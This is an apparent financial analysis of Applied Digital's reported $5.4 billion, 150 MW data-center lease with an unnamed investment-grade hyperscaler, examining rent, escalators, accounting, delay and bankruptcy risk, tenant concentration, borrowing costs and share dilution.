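The $5.4 billion is 18 years of rent, averaging $300 million a year, which Applied Digital expects to collect between about 2028 and 2046. But if the new lease is like the company's leases with CoreWeave, the tenant could cancel without paying anything if construction is delayed long enough.

### The terms of the lease

The table gives the main terms Applied Digital announced, as reported by Faisal and by Stenlund (2026) in the Swedish business article *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder*.

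| Term | November 2026 lease |
|---|---|
| Tenant | Unnamed "tier-one" investment-grade hyperscaler |
| Critical IT load | 150 MW |
| Base term | 18 years |
| Contracted revenue | about $5.4 billion |
| Longest possible term | 33 years |
| Revenue if the tenant uses every renewal | about $12.7 billion |
| First delivery | First half of 2028 |
| Conditions for delivery | Development milestones, utility arrangements, regulatory approvals |

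The renewal years, which would begin around 2046, account for $7.3 billion of the $12.7 billion total, more than the base term.

Applied Digital's contracted revenue rose from about $36 billion to more than $41 billion. The company estimates that the total would be close to $100 billion if tenants used every renewal option in their leases.

Applied Digital's leases at Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 are larger in both capacity and value than the new lease, although Scott's headline calls the new one the company's biggest ever. It does have the longest base term, 18 years compared with 15 for the others.

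### The location

Scott wrote that the new lease is at the 400 MW Polaris Forge 1 campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. That can't be right as stated, because CoreWeave already leases all 400 MW. The same article describes CoreWeave as the only tenant there.

The hyperscaler has not taken over one of CoreWeave's buildings either. CoreWeave's leases on its two 150 MW buildings are worth about $4 billion each, so replacing one with a $5.4 billion lease would have raised contracted revenue by only about $1.4 billion, to less than $38 billion.

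The location of the leased data center is best treated as undisclosed. Neither Faisal nor Stenlund names a site, and Scott's description is too confused to identify one. Applied Digital could put up another building in Ellendale. In 2025 Verdict reported that more than 1 GW of further power for the campus was in load studies, in which a utility checks whether the grid can supply a new customer.

Most of the power for the new lease may come from connections that Applied Digital already had in June, perhaps at an existing campus. The company counted about 2.15 GW of grid-connected power across its five campuses in June and 2.2 GW in November, an increase of only about 50 MW. The lease would need roughly 215 MW at Polaris Forge 3's ratio of utility power to critical IT load. This evidence is weak, because both totals are rounded and the company still has to complete utility arrangements for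 the lease.

### Rent per megawatt

The new lease's rent averages $2.0 million per MW per year, which is $5.4 billion of contracted revenue divided by 150 MW of capacity and the 18-year base term.

The table repeats this calculation for the earlier leases. The values of the two May 2025 CoreWeave leases come from Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator.

| Lease | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue | Average rent per MW per year |
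|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, first building | 100 MW | 15 years | about $3.0 billion | $2.00 million |
| CoreWeave, second building | 150 MW | 15 years | about $4.0 billion | $1.78 million |
| Polaris Forge 2 | 200 MW | 15 years | about $5.0 billion | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | 15 years | about $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
| Polaris Forge 3 | 300 MW | 15 years | about $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
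| Delta Forge 2 | 210 MW | 15 years | about $5.2 billion | $1.65 million |
| **November 2026 lease** | **150 MW** | **18 years** | **about $5.4 billion** | **$2.00 million** |

The reported 20% premium is correct for average rent. The new tenant pays 20% more per MW than the hyperscalers at Polaris Forge 2, Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3, and 21% more than at Delta Forge 2.

The new tenant is an investment-grade company, but it agreed to pay the same average rent as CoreWeave did for its first building. CoreWeave has a much weaker credit rating, and landlords usually want more rent from a riskier tenant.

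### How much of the premium is there in the first year

If a lease has an escalator (a fixed yearly rent increase), a longer term raises the average annual rent because the extra years are the most expensive. Applied Digital has not announced an escalator for the new lease, but the two published totals are enough to estimate one.

The base term averages $2.0 million per MW per year. The 15 renewal years average $7.3 billion ÷ (150 MW × 15 years), or $3.24 million. Suppose that the rent rises by the same percentage, *g*, every year from the first to the thirty-third. The total over *n* years is then:

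**total rent = first-year rent × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) ÷ g**

Dividing the 33-year total by the 18-year total removes the first-year rent from the equation:

**12.7 ÷ 5.4 = ((1 + g)³³ − 1) ÷ ((1 + g)¹⁸ − 1)**

The left side is 2.35, and the right side is also 2.35 with a 3% escalator. First-year rent is then about $1.54 million per MW, rising to $2.54 million in year 18.

The same method works for Delta Forge 2, where the tenant would pay $12.7 billion over 30 years. It also works for Polaris Forge 3 if that lease can run for 30 years too. Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus* put the Polaris Forge 3 lease at up to $18.2 billion.

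| Lease | Estimated escalator | Estimated first-year rent per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 3 | 2.4% | $1.40 million |
| Delta Forge 2 | 2.5% | $1.38 million |
| **November 2026 lease** | **3.0%** | **$1.54 million** |

On these estimates, the new lease's starting rent is about 11% higher than Delta Forge 2's, and both leases are due to start in the first half of 2028. The steeper escalator adds about 5% and the three extra years add about 4%, which accounts for the rest of the 21% gap in average rent. Over the first 15 years, the new lease averages $1.91 million per MW, about 15% more than Delta Forge 2 and close to the increase of "north of 15%" that management had promised for expansion leases.

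The 11% first-year premium is approximate because the announced totals are rounded. If each total is off by up to $50 million, the premium could be anywhere from 6% to 16%.

The estimate also assumes that the rent doesn't reset when the tenant renews. A 2% escalator followed by a 20% rent increase at the first renewal would produce the same totals of $5.4 billion and $12.7 billion. The first-year rent would then be $1.68 million per MW, 21% more than the estimate for Delta Forge 2.

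The rent could reset at renewal. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains the lease that CoreWeave signed in August 2025 for its third building. That lease includes a date on which the base rent escalates, which supports the idea of an escalator, but it defines the rent for renewal periods separately.

### When the payments are due

US companies that rent out property must publish a schedule of the minimum payments their tenants owe. *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio* (Prior, 2026) gives the following amounts from the company's quarterly filing of 7 October. They exclude the November lease, and the fourth row is the total minus the other rows.

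| Period | Minimum lease payments due |
|---|---|
| September 2026 to May 2027 | $0.47 billion |
| June 2027 to May 2028 | $1.58 billion |
| June 2028 to May 2029 | $2.36 billion |
| June 2029 to May 2031 | about $4.7 billion |
| After May 2031 | $26.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$35.7 billion** |

Tenants owe only about 1% of the money before June 2027, and three quarters of it after May 2031. The new lease will make the total larger but won't bring in rent any sooner. Even if the first hall opens in January 2028, the tenant will pay rent for at most five months of the fiscal year ending that May.

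The schedule also casts doubt on the escalator estimates. Management expects all 1,410 MW of the earlier leases to be open by the year that starts in June 2028. The $2.36 billion due that year is $1.67 million per MW, just below the average of $1.71 million over the full base terms. If rents rose by about 2.5% a year, they would start well below the average, and the figure for that year would be nearer $1.5 million. Payments then stay level at about $2.35 billion a year for the following two years.

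One explanation is that the earlier leases have small escalators or none during the base term, and the rent steps up at renewal. Another is that the schedule includes extra payments in the early years. If the rents at Delta Forge 2 and in the new lease are both flat until renewal, the first-year premium is the full 21%, so the 11% is only a rough estimate.

### How the rent becomes reported revenue

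Applied Digital uses its own definition of contracted revenue. The figure is similar to total minimum lease payments, which were $35.7 billion before the November lease, when contracted revenue was $36.2 billion. Rent that CoreWeave had already paid explains part of the difference, and rounding may explain much of the rest.

Under the US accounting standard ASC 842, a landlord can't record rent as revenue until the commencement date, when it makes the space available to the tenant. Signing the lease therefore added nothing to Applied Digital's reported revenue or profit.

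For an operating lease, the usual kind for a building, the landlord then spreads the total fixed rent evenly over the years of the term. It counts renewal years only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew. A tenant that can wait until 2046 to decide would rarely meet that test in 2028, so the calculation should exclude the $7.3 billion for the renewal years.

The November lease would then add $300 million a year to revenue, regardless of how much the tenant pays that year. The table shows the difference between revenue and payments if the escalator is 3% and all 150 MW start on the same day.

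| Year of the lease | Rent paid | Revenue reported | Revenue reported so far but not yet paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $231 million | $300 million | $69 million |
| 5 | $260 million | $300 million | $276 million |
| 10 | $301 million | $300 million | $356 million |
| 15 | $349 million | $300 million | $211 million |
| 18 | $381 million | $300 million | $0 |

In the first year, Applied Digital would report 30% more revenue from the lease than it received in cash. It would record the difference as an asset because the tenant owes it under the contract, but it couldn't use that money to pay interest or builders. The gap would start to close in year 10, and there would be no gap if the rent were flat.

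Reported revenue also includes much more than base rent. The August 2025 lease with CoreWeave has a separate category, "additional rent", for everything else the tenant owes the landlord. In the quarter to the end of August 2026, Applied Digital's base rent was $65.8 million, according to Scott, or less than a fifth of its revenue.

### What has to happen before the rent starts

Applied Digital has to reach its development milestones, arrange electricity supply and obtain regulatory approvals before it can deliver the new capacity. The August 2025 lease with CoreWeave is a useful example of how a finished building starts to generate rent.

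That lease divides the building into six phases, each a single data hall with its own commencement date. Before that date, the tenant can enter the hall to inspect it and begin its own installation work. An outside firm tests the power, cooling and other infrastructure, which must pass "Level 5" of the agreed criteria. In the industry, this usually means running all the systems together under a simulated load and checking how they respond to failures. The testing firm confirms the result in a letter, and Applied Digital then sends the tenant a notice that records the delivery and confirms the commencement date.

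The lease also sets conditions that each hall must meet before its commencement date, but Applied Digital blacked them out in the public copy.

If the November lease works the same way, the rent will start in stages. Applied Digital expects delivery to begin in the first half of 2028, so the full $300 million a year may not start until later.

The schedule leaves little room for delay. Applied Digital announced the lease about 19 months before the end of June 2028. For the whole building to be ready by then, construction has to start by the end of 2026 if it takes 18 months, the upper end of the company's usual range. Opening only the first hall would take less time.

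Getting electricity may be harder to speed up than construction, because the utility decides when it can connect a site. Permits depend on public authorities, and opposition to data centers has grown. Prior reported that Jeffrey Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at the broker LPL Financial, expected political resistance to slow data center construction, "though probably not until 2028". The new capacity is due that year.

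### What a delay could cost

A short delay mostly postpones the rent. In the August 2025 lease, each phase's term runs from its own commencement date, so a hall that opens three months late should also earn its last rent three months later. Each month of delay to the whole building would postpone about $19 million, based on the estimated first-year rent, while Applied Digital kept paying interest on its construction debt.

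A long delay could end the lease. Under the May 2025 leases, CoreWeave can terminate if Applied Digital has not met certain installation and delivery requirements by a set date, subject to limited exceptions. CoreWeave would then owe nothing further under that lease, including the termination fee, which applies only if it terminates for its own convenience.

Tenants don't always cancel when a data center misses a date. In the 2025 filing, Applied Digital committed to starting service in CoreWeave's second building on specified dates in the first half of 2026. Neither half of the building was reported live until July or later, but CoreWeave kept the building. Applied Digital described the phases as on schedule, so the two companies may have agreed on later dates.

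Leases often excuse delays caused by events outside a party's control, known as force majeure, so some delays may not count against the landlord. Who bears the cost of a utility's delay could depend on whether a late grid connection qualifies as force majeure. The August 2025 lease defines the term, but Applied Digital redacted the entire definition.

The tenant can also have claims that don't involve terminating the lease. CoreWeave receives credits if service falls below agreed levels, along with what Applied Digital calls "other customary tenant remedies". Subsidiaries own the buildings and sign the leases, but the parent company guaranteed their obligations under the May 2025 leases, so CoreWeave could pursue the parent as well. The August 2025 lease defines a cap on the landlord's liability, but the amount is blacked out.

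Applied Digital warns in its annual report that tenants may be able to end their leases after significant construction delays, and that it might not find a new tenant quickly or on profitable terms. Prior also found that the company must use certain termination fees to repay its 7% bonds due in 2031 unless it secures a replacement tenant.

A tenant that still needed the space would have little reason to cancel over a delay. Cancellation is most likely when demand for data centers has fallen, which is also when Applied Digital would find it hardest to replace the lost rent. If rents keep rising instead, losing a tenant might cost the company little, because it could let a powered building to someone else for more.

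## What an unnamed tenant's promise is worth

The new tenant is very unlikely to run out of money before 2046 if Applied Digital described it accurately and the business with the credit rating is the one that owes the rent. The second condition is more doubtful, because news reports of the lease don't cover who signed or guaranteed it.

### Who the tenant might be

Applied Digital called its unnamed tenant "tier-one" and investment-grade. "Tier-one" has no fixed definition, so only the investment-grade label is informative about the tenant's finances.

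CoreWeave can't be the tenant, because its credit rating is below investment grade. The published totals are consistent with this, since the investment-grade share of contracted revenue rose to about 75% with the new lease and would have fallen to about 61% if CoreWeave had signed it.

The tenant could be the customer that leased Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2. Sirois, citing Applied Digital's chief financial officer, describes that customer as a "Tier 1" investment-grade hyperscaler, which is close to the wording used for the new tenant in November. The tenant could also be the Polaris Forge 2 customer, which has the right of first refusal on another 800 MW at that campus. If the new building is there, Applied Digital had to offer the space to that customer first.

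The tenant seems somewhat more likely to be an existing customer than a new one. When Applied Digital won a new tenant in April, it put the word "new" in the headline and wrote about diversifying its customer base. Neither Faisal nor Stenlund mentions a fourth tenant. But the company had also been open about repeat business. When Applied Digital (2026) announced the Polaris Forge 3 lease in May, it said that the Delta Forge 1 tenant had signed again.

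The most specific list comes from chief executive Wes Cummins, who told CNBC that the pool of tenants included Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to an October 2025 report in the trade publication TechInformed. The list covers most of the large American companies that could rent such a building and doesn't single out any of them.

Cummins said confidentiality terms prevented Applied Digital from naming the Polaris Forge 2 customer. Hyperscalers have good reasons to ask for such terms, because being named shows competitors where they are adding capacity and can weaken their position in talks with landowners, utilities and local officials.

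### What US rules let the company withhold

US rules usually allow a listed company to keep a large customer anonymous. When a company signs a material agreement outside its ordinary business, it must file a Form 8-K naming the parties within four business days. But leasing data centers is Applied Digital's ordinary business, so a lease normally falls under the rule only if the company is "substantially dependent" on that lease.

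Applied Digital named CoreWeave in its 2025 filings, when CoreWeave was its only AI tenant. The new lease is about 13% of contracted revenue, so the company can more easily treat it as ordinary business.

Even when a company has to file a contract, it can black out parts of it. Since 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has let companies do this without asking first, as long as the information is immaterial to investors and of a kind the company keeps confidential. SEC staff can demand the full text to check. Applied Digital redacted its August 2025 lease with CoreWeave this way.

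The accounting standard ASC 280 requires a company to disclose in its annual accounts when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, and the amount, but not the customer's name. The SEC used to require the name if losing the customer would seriously harm the business. In 2020 it replaced that rule with a general duty to describe any material dependence on customers.

The 10% test counts revenue already earned, so the new lease can't affect it before 2028. Once all the leases are running, the new one would account for about 11% of the roughly $2.7 billion in yearly rent. A new customer might then appear in the accounts as an extra anonymous entry, while an existing customer's entry would grow. Shareholders could therefore learn whether the tenant was new without learning its name.

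Applied Digital would risk fraud claims if it called its unnamed tenant investment-grade knowing that this was false, so outsiders have some reason to trust the label even though they can't check it.

### What "investment grade" covers

The rating agency S&P Global Ratings divides investment grade into ten steps, from AAA down to BBB-. In late 2025 it rated Microsoft AAA and Oracle BBB, only two steps above speculative grade. Both companies were on Cummins's list, and a lease with either would count equally toward the 75%.

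In S&P's records since 1981, about 2% of investment-grade companies on average have defaulted within ten years, compared with about 20% of speculative-grade companies. Within investment grade, the ten-year rate is below 1% for companies rated AA and about 3% for those rated BBB. S&P groups companies by their rating at the start of the ten years, so these figures include companies that it later downgraded.

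The averages are an imperfect guide to this lease. The rent runs until about 2046, longer than the usual tables cover, and the records come from all industries, with few close precedents for hyperscalers' spending on AI.

A credit rating also applies to a particular legal entity. Large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries, and a parent company generally doesn't owe its subsidiary's rent unless it signs or guarantees the lease. In June Applied Digital described about 70% of its contracted revenue as "backed by" investment-grade hyperscalers. That suggests support from the rated companies but doesn't establish that they guaranteed every payment.

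A guarantee can also cover only part of the rent. In September 2025 Google agreed to back a lease that the AI cloud company Fluidstack had signed with Cipher, one of Applied Digital's competitors. The lease was worth about $3 billion over ten years, and Google limited its commitment to $1.4 billion.

Lenders normally see the tenant's name and any guarantee before they finance a building, so the terms of a loan are indirect evidence of the tenant's credit. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model* treats the Delta Forge 1 lease as this kind of evidence. But when Applied Digital announced that lease, it said it expected to obtain $600 million in credit, of which up to $300 million was for a building leased to CoreWeave. Lenders' support for that building reveals little about the unnamed tenant.

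### What take-or-pay protects against

Applied Digital's take-or-pay clauses protect the company if a tenant can afford the rent but no longer needs the space, perhaps because demand for AI has fallen or more efficient chips do the same work with less power.

Faisal wrote that the tenant "must still want 150 megawatts of capacity when the doors open in 2028". That isn't quite right if the lease is take-or-pay, because the tenant would then have to pay whether or not it still wanted the capacity, as long as Applied Digital delivered on time. The reports on the November lease don't mention a take-or-pay clause, but Sirois notes that management aims for one in its contracts.

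The clause gives much less protection if the tenant goes bankrupt. The US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt tenant keep or reject its lease. For commercial property, the tenant normally has 120 days to decide, and a court can add 90 more. The tenant must pay rent in the meantime. To keep the lease, it has to make up any missed payments and show that it can pay in the future. It may also transfer the lease to another company that can pay the rent.

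If the tenant rejects the lease, the law caps the landlord's claim for future rent. The cap is one year's rent or 15% of the remainder, whichever is greater, and the 15% can't exceed three years' rent. (Courts disagree about whether to take 15% of the remaining rent or of the remaining time.)

Suppose that rent was a flat $300 million a year, and that the new tenant went bankrupt after three years and rejected the lease. The tenant would have owed another $4.5 billion over the remaining 15 years, but Applied Digital could claim only $675 million, plus any rent already overdue. Applied Digital would usually share what was left with other unsecured creditors, so if they received 40 cents on the dollar, it would collect $270 million. Any further recovery would have to come from a replacement tenant.

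A parent guarantee is most valuable when the tenant goes bankrupt. Most courts apply the cap on a landlord's claim only to the bankrupt company, so a solvent parent that guaranteed the rent could still owe the full amount.

### Expected loss over 18 years

The expected loss is the average loss over many leases like this one, most of which would lose nothing:

**expected loss = expected unpaid rent × share of it that the landlord can't recover**

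The example below uses S&P's ten-year default rates and assumes that the risk is the same every year. Rent is $300 million a year and stops in the year of default. The example also assumes that the landlord recovers half of the lost rent from a new tenant and from claims against the old one. The actual share would depend mostly on demand for data centers at the time.

| | Investment grade | Speculative grade |
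|---|---|---|
| Default within 10 years | 2% | 20% |
| Equivalent rate per year | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Default within 18 years | 3.6% | 33% |
| Expected unpaid rent | about $100 million | about $1 billion |
| **Expected loss after recovering half** | **about $50 million** | **about $500 million** |
| Expected loss as a share of $5.4 billion | about 1% | about 9% |

The expected loss is about two months' rent with an investment-grade tenant and about 20 months' rent with a speculative-grade one. The 20-month figure is probably somewhat too high, because weak companies that survive their first years tend to become safer.

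On these assumptions, a speculative-grade tenant would have to pay about 9% more rent to offset its higher risk of default. The new tenant will pay as much per MW as CoreWeave does for its first building, so the new lease is better for Applied Digital after adjusting for credit risk.

### CoreWeave

The new lease cut CoreWeave's share of contracted revenue from about 30% to 26%, but CoreWeave was the only AI tenant paying rent in early October. Although investment-grade tenants account for 75% of contracted revenue, Applied Digital will collect most of that revenue in the 2030s and 2040s, and its AI rent in late 2026 depended on CoreWeave, a much weaker company.

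CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to buy computing equipment. Sirois put its debt at almost nine times its equity and its planned capital spending for 2026 at $37 billion to $39 billion. Scott reported that CoreWeave expected interest expense of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter. CoreWeave's rent to Applied Digital averages about $180 million a quarter when all 400 MW are open, roughly a sixth of that interest expense.

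Scott also reported that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded close to 18% on 25 November. Bond yields rise when investors fear that a borrower won't pay. If government bonds yield about 4%, investors were demanding 14 percentage points more to hold CoreWeave's debt. Investors are commonly assumed to lose 60% of their money in a default, so the extra yield implies a default rate of about 23% a year (14% divided by 60%).

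The true expectation was probably lower, because investors also want compensation for uncertainty and for bonds that are hard to sell. But even half of 23% would be about five times the historical average for speculative-grade companies. The yield comes from a single secondhand report, so the calculation only roughly indicates how worried bondholders were.

Scott argues that take-or-pay limits Applied Digital's direct exposure to CoreWeave, but it does so only while CoreWeave is solvent. If CoreWeave went bankrupt and rejected all its leases with 14 years left, it would leave about $10 billion of rent unpaid. The bankruptcy cap on landlords' claims would limit Applied Digital's claim to roughly $1.5 billion.

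But even in a bankruptcy, rejection is far from certain. CoreWeave earns its revenue by renting out computers and needs buildings to house them. It also pays about $1.83 million per MW on average, less than the new tenant agreed to pay. A reorganized CoreWeave, or a company that bought its business, would have good reason to keep the Ellendale leases as long as demand held up. Applied Digital's risk of losing its tenant is therefore lower than the bondholders' risk of losing money.

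### The mix of tenants

The new lease may increase Applied Digital's dependence on a company other than CoreWeave. The table shows each customer's share of contracted revenue under the three possibilities for the tenant's identity.

| Customer | Before the new lease | If the Delta Forge customer signed | If the Polaris Forge 2 customer signed | If a new customer signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 30% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
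| Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 | **56%** | **62%** | **49%** | **49%** |
| Polaris Forge 2 | 14% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
| New customer | – | – | – | 13% |

In every case, the largest customer accounts for about half or more of the contracted revenue. Spreading the same rent over several equally rated tenants wouldn't change the expected loss, but it would make a very large loss much less likely.

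Dependence on a customer described as "high investment-grade" is a bigger danger than default. A fault in Applied Digital's standard building design could lead to claims from the same customer at several campuses. The company also hopes to lease more sites, so it may hesitate to enforce a contract strictly against the customer most likely to lease the next one. Its June announcement lists "dependence on principal customers" among the risks to its business.

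Renewals are concentrated too. If Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 all open on schedule, their base terms will start to expire within about nine months of one another, in 2042 and early 2043. One customer would then decide whether to renew leases on 810 MW, about half of the capacity now under contract.

The tenants' finances may also be linked. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus. If Microsoft is also one of Applied Digital's unnamed tenants, a cut in Microsoft's AI spending could weaken CoreWeave and reduce demand for new leases at the same time.

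## What is left for shareholders after construction, interest and new shares

Lenders will receive most of the new lease's rent for years. At the interest rate Applied Digital accepted in December 2026, the lease is probably worth $200 million to $340 million more than its building will cost. The rally added about $0.7 billion to the company's market value by Monday's close, but about $0.2 billion of that remained on Tuesday.

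### Who gets paid before shareholders

Operating costs come out of the rent first, leaving net operating income (NOI), which is measured before interest, depreciation and company overheads. In the quarter to the end of May 2026, Applied Digital reported NOI of $39.9 million on base rent of $44.1 million, or about 90 cents per dollar of rent. The margin is high partly because tenants reimburse some of the running costs separately.

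Lenders come next. A subsidiary owns each building and borrows against it by issuing senior secured notes, which are bonds backed by specific assets and repaid before other debt. The subsidiary has to pay the interest, and eventually the principal, before its owners can count on any of the rent.

Macquarie Asset Management is paid after the lenders. It agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the AI data center business, and a machine-made summary of *Applied Digital Reports Fiscal First Quarter 2026 Results* mentions an initial $112.5 million for Polaris Forge 2. Macquarie's preferred units earn a fixed dividend, and its common units entitle it to a share of what remains. Under the original January 2025 agreement, the common stake was 15% of the business.

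At the end of May 2026, outside investors' stake in the business, probably almost all Macquarie's, was $1.96 billion on Applied Digital's balance sheet. The preferred dividend for the August quarter was $60.1 million, according to Scott, which works out to about 12% a year. Applied Digital paid it "in kind", by adding to what it owes Macquarie instead of paying cash. This saves cash during construction, but a claim growing 12% a year doubles in about six years.

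Company overheads also reduce what is left for shareholders. Selling, general and administrative expenses were $332.1 million in the year to May 2026, compared with net operating income of $90.4 million. Much of the expense was stock given to employees, which uses no cash but increases the number of shares. Overheads should grow more slowly than rent as buildings open, since one head office can run several campuses.

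### Why interest comes before rent

Applied Digital's interest bill exceeded its base rent in the quarter to the end of August 2026. Prior reported that this was the first time. Base rent was $65.8 million. In November Scott put the interest at $113.1 million, but Prior and a later article by Scott put it at $77.4 million.

The larger figure is probably closer to what lenders charged. Debt was about $6.4 billion at the end of August, and interest at an average rate of 7.5% would be $120 million a quarter. The $35.7 million difference could be interest that Applied Digital earned on its cash, which fell from $4.2 billion to $2.9 billion over the quarter and would have earned about that much at 4% a year. The difference could also be interest that the company added to the recorded cost of unfinished buildings, as US accounting rules require.

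Companies that build with borrowed money normally owe interest before they collect rent. Applied Digital sells notes for a whole building near the start of construction and pays interest on the full amount from then on, but the tenant pays nothing until its data halls are ready. If the company borrows $1.59 billion at 7% and construction takes 18 months, it owes $167 million of interest before the building opens. Interest earned on unspent money offsets some of this, and a debt service reserve can cover part of the rest. The reserve is cash from the note sale that the subsidiary keeps for interest payments.

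Rent should soon exceed interest on the existing debt. Scott reported that management expected in October to open more than 600 MW over the following 12 months, compared with 250 MW in the previous 12. Tenants owe about $1.58 billion in the year from June 2027, while interest at the August quarter's higher figure is about $450 million a year. But the company has to borrow much more before it can open all of its leased buildings.

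Scott reported that shareholders' loss in the August quarter was $221 million, or 76 cents a share. About half of it came from stock awards worth $41.3 million and a $67.5 million accounting loss on an investment, two unusual items that used no cash.

### What a building costs

Applied Digital has not announced a construction cost for the new building. The company's only estimate for another campus is from October 2025. According to the summary of the *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, management expected Polaris Forge 2 to cost $3 billion for 300 MW, which works out to $10 million per MW.

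A more recent estimate is higher. In October 2026, JPMorgan credit analysts estimated that three campuses would need about $9.7 billion in financing, Scott reported. The campuses are almost certainly Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, which have 810 MW under lease, so the estimate comes to about $12 million per MW. About 80% of the financing would be debt.

JPMorgan's figure is the amount to be raised, which may include interest during construction and cash reserves, and may leave out what Applied Digital had already spent on the sites. The calculations below use $12 million per MW, or $1.8 billion for the new building's 150 MW.

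### Cummins's spread

Chief executive Wes Cummins said on CNBC on 18 November, five days before the lease announcement, that Applied Digital earned yields "in the low double digits" from its customers and borrowed at around 7%, and that "we take the spread in between in locked in contracts".

Yield here means a building's yearly NOI divided by its cost. At a cost of $12 million per MW, the earlier hyperscaler leases yield about 12.5% on their average rent, which fits Cummins's description. First-year rent on the new lease is an estimated $231 million. If Applied Digital keeps 90% of it, NOI is $208 million and the first-year yield is 11.6%.

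Suppose Applied Digital borrowed the whole cost at 7%. For every $100 spent on the building, it would collect $11.60 in the first year, pay $7 in interest and have $4.60 left. At 9.6%, it would have $2 left.

The leases fix the rent for 15 or 18 years, but the interest rate on the debt is fixed for only about five. The large note issues all mature in 2030 or 2031, when most of the leases will still have more than ten years to run. Applied Digital will then have to replace billions of dollars of debt in a short period, at whatever rate lenders want. The spread could widen or shrink as a result, because the rent will stay the same. Scott considers the repayment schedule a long runway, since more than 80% of the debt principal falls due in fiscal 2031 or later.

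### The cost of borrowing has risen

Applied Digital usually finances a building in stages. It starts work with a revolving credit line, which it can draw and repay as needed. It may then take a short-term bridge loan, which it repays with money from selling the long-term notes shown in the table.

| Sold | Amount | Interest rate | Buildings | Borrowed per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | CoreWeave's first two, 250 MW | $9.4 million |
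| March to May 2026 | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | Polaris Forge 2, 200 MW | $10.8 million |
| June 2026 | $1.59 billion | 7.00% | CoreWeave's third, 150 MW | $10.6 million |
| **December 2026** | **$1.49 billion** | **8.50%** | **Delta Forge 1, 150 MW** | **$9.9 million** |

Lenders who bought the 9.25% notes took on CoreWeave's credit risk while its second building was still under construction. In 2026 CoreWeave added a $50 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) and guarantees from its main company. These gave the lenders more protection but didn't lower the rate on notes already sold.

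The December notes are the first since the new lease. secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital prices $1.49B 8.500% secured notes* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing of 8 December, reports that investors paid 95.607 cents for each dollar of principal. Applied Digital receives about $1.42 billion before fees but has to repay $1.49 billion. If it repays the notes in one sum after five years, the effective interest rate is about 9.6% a year.

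Scott argued in November that an interest rate near 7% would support the optimistic case for the shares, while one near 9.25% would send a good part of the contracted rent to lenders. The December rate is at the high end of Scott's range, so Cummins's "7% range" was out of date within three weeks.

A weaker tenant can't explain the increase. The filing identifies the tenant at Delta Forge 1 as a subsidiary of Meta Platforms, so Meta is also the customer at Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2. (Applied Digital still hasn't named the tenant in the November lease.) In June, Applied Digital paid 7% to finance a building for CoreWeave, a far riskier customer than Meta.

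Construction risk may explain part of Applied Digital's borrowing cost. On 3 December CoreWeave borrowed $4.4 billion at about 7.4%, in a loan that also relied on a contract with Meta. Computing capacity from about 60,000 Nvidia GPUs backs that loan, whereas the money for Delta Forge 1 is for a building that Applied Digital still has to finish. Market conditions had also worsened. The landlord Galaxy Digital had paid 9.875% in July on notes for a campus leased to CoreWeave, and AI stocks fell sharply on 4 December.

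The December deal also leaves shareholders with the risk of cost overruns, because Applied Digital, the listed parent, gave a completion guarantee, which commits it to supply whatever money its subsidiary needs to finish the building on time. Before spending the new money on construction, the company must repay a bridge loan taken out on 20 November. It must also use some of the money to fund reserves and pay fees (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived*).

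### How much Applied Digital still has to raise

On 2 November Cummins said about 800 MW of leased capacity still needed funding. The December notes fund 150 MW of that, but the new lease adds 150 MW, so about 800 MW still needs funding.

On the day of the lease announcement, chief financial officer Saidal Mohmand said he expected to finance the rest of Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 in the first quarter of 2027, and Delta Forge 2 in the second. The reported timetable doesn't include the new building.

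Applied Digital can't pay for construction out of its earnings. Its operations produced $89.7 million of cash in the year to May 2026, while capital spending was $2.87 billion. It spent another $2.07 billion in the August quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.

The interest rate on the three campuses' debt therefore matters more to shareholders than the new lease. On the $7.8 billion of debt in JPMorgan's estimate, paying 9.6% instead of 7% would cost about $200 million more a year. That is about a sixth of the three campuses' average NOI, and nearly as much as the new building's NOI in its first year.

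On 4 December the technology writer Ed Zitron warned that Applied Digital needed $10 billion to build data centers for CoreWeave, and that both companies faced collapse if it couldn't raise the money. The amount is about right, but most of the unfunded buildings are for Meta. Scott also noted that CoreWeave's loan of 3 December, which prompted the warning, relates to equipment in another landlord's building. Failing to raise the money would still be very serious for Applied Digital, because tenants may be able to leave if their buildings are late enough.

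### New shares

Dilution is the fall in each share's claim on a company when the company issues new shares. Applied Digital had an average of 201 million shares outstanding in the year to May 2025 and, judging by its loss per share, about 291 million in the quarter to August 2026.

The share count on particular dates is a better measure of one investor's dilution. Applied Digital had 225 million shares at the end of May 2025, 288 million a year later and 302 million by mid-November 2026. An investor who owned 1% of the company in May 2025 and bought no more shares would have owned about 0.74% by mid-November 2026.

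The company received money for many of those shares and put it into data centers, so this isn't automatically a loss. How much new shares dilute existing shareholders depends heavily on the share price. If lenders provide $1.59 billion toward the new building, as they did for one of the same size in June, Applied Digital has to find the other $210 million. Raising that by selling shares at Monday's close of $13.82 would take about 15 million new shares, or 5% of the total. At the June price of $46.59, it would have taken 4.5 million, or 1.5%.

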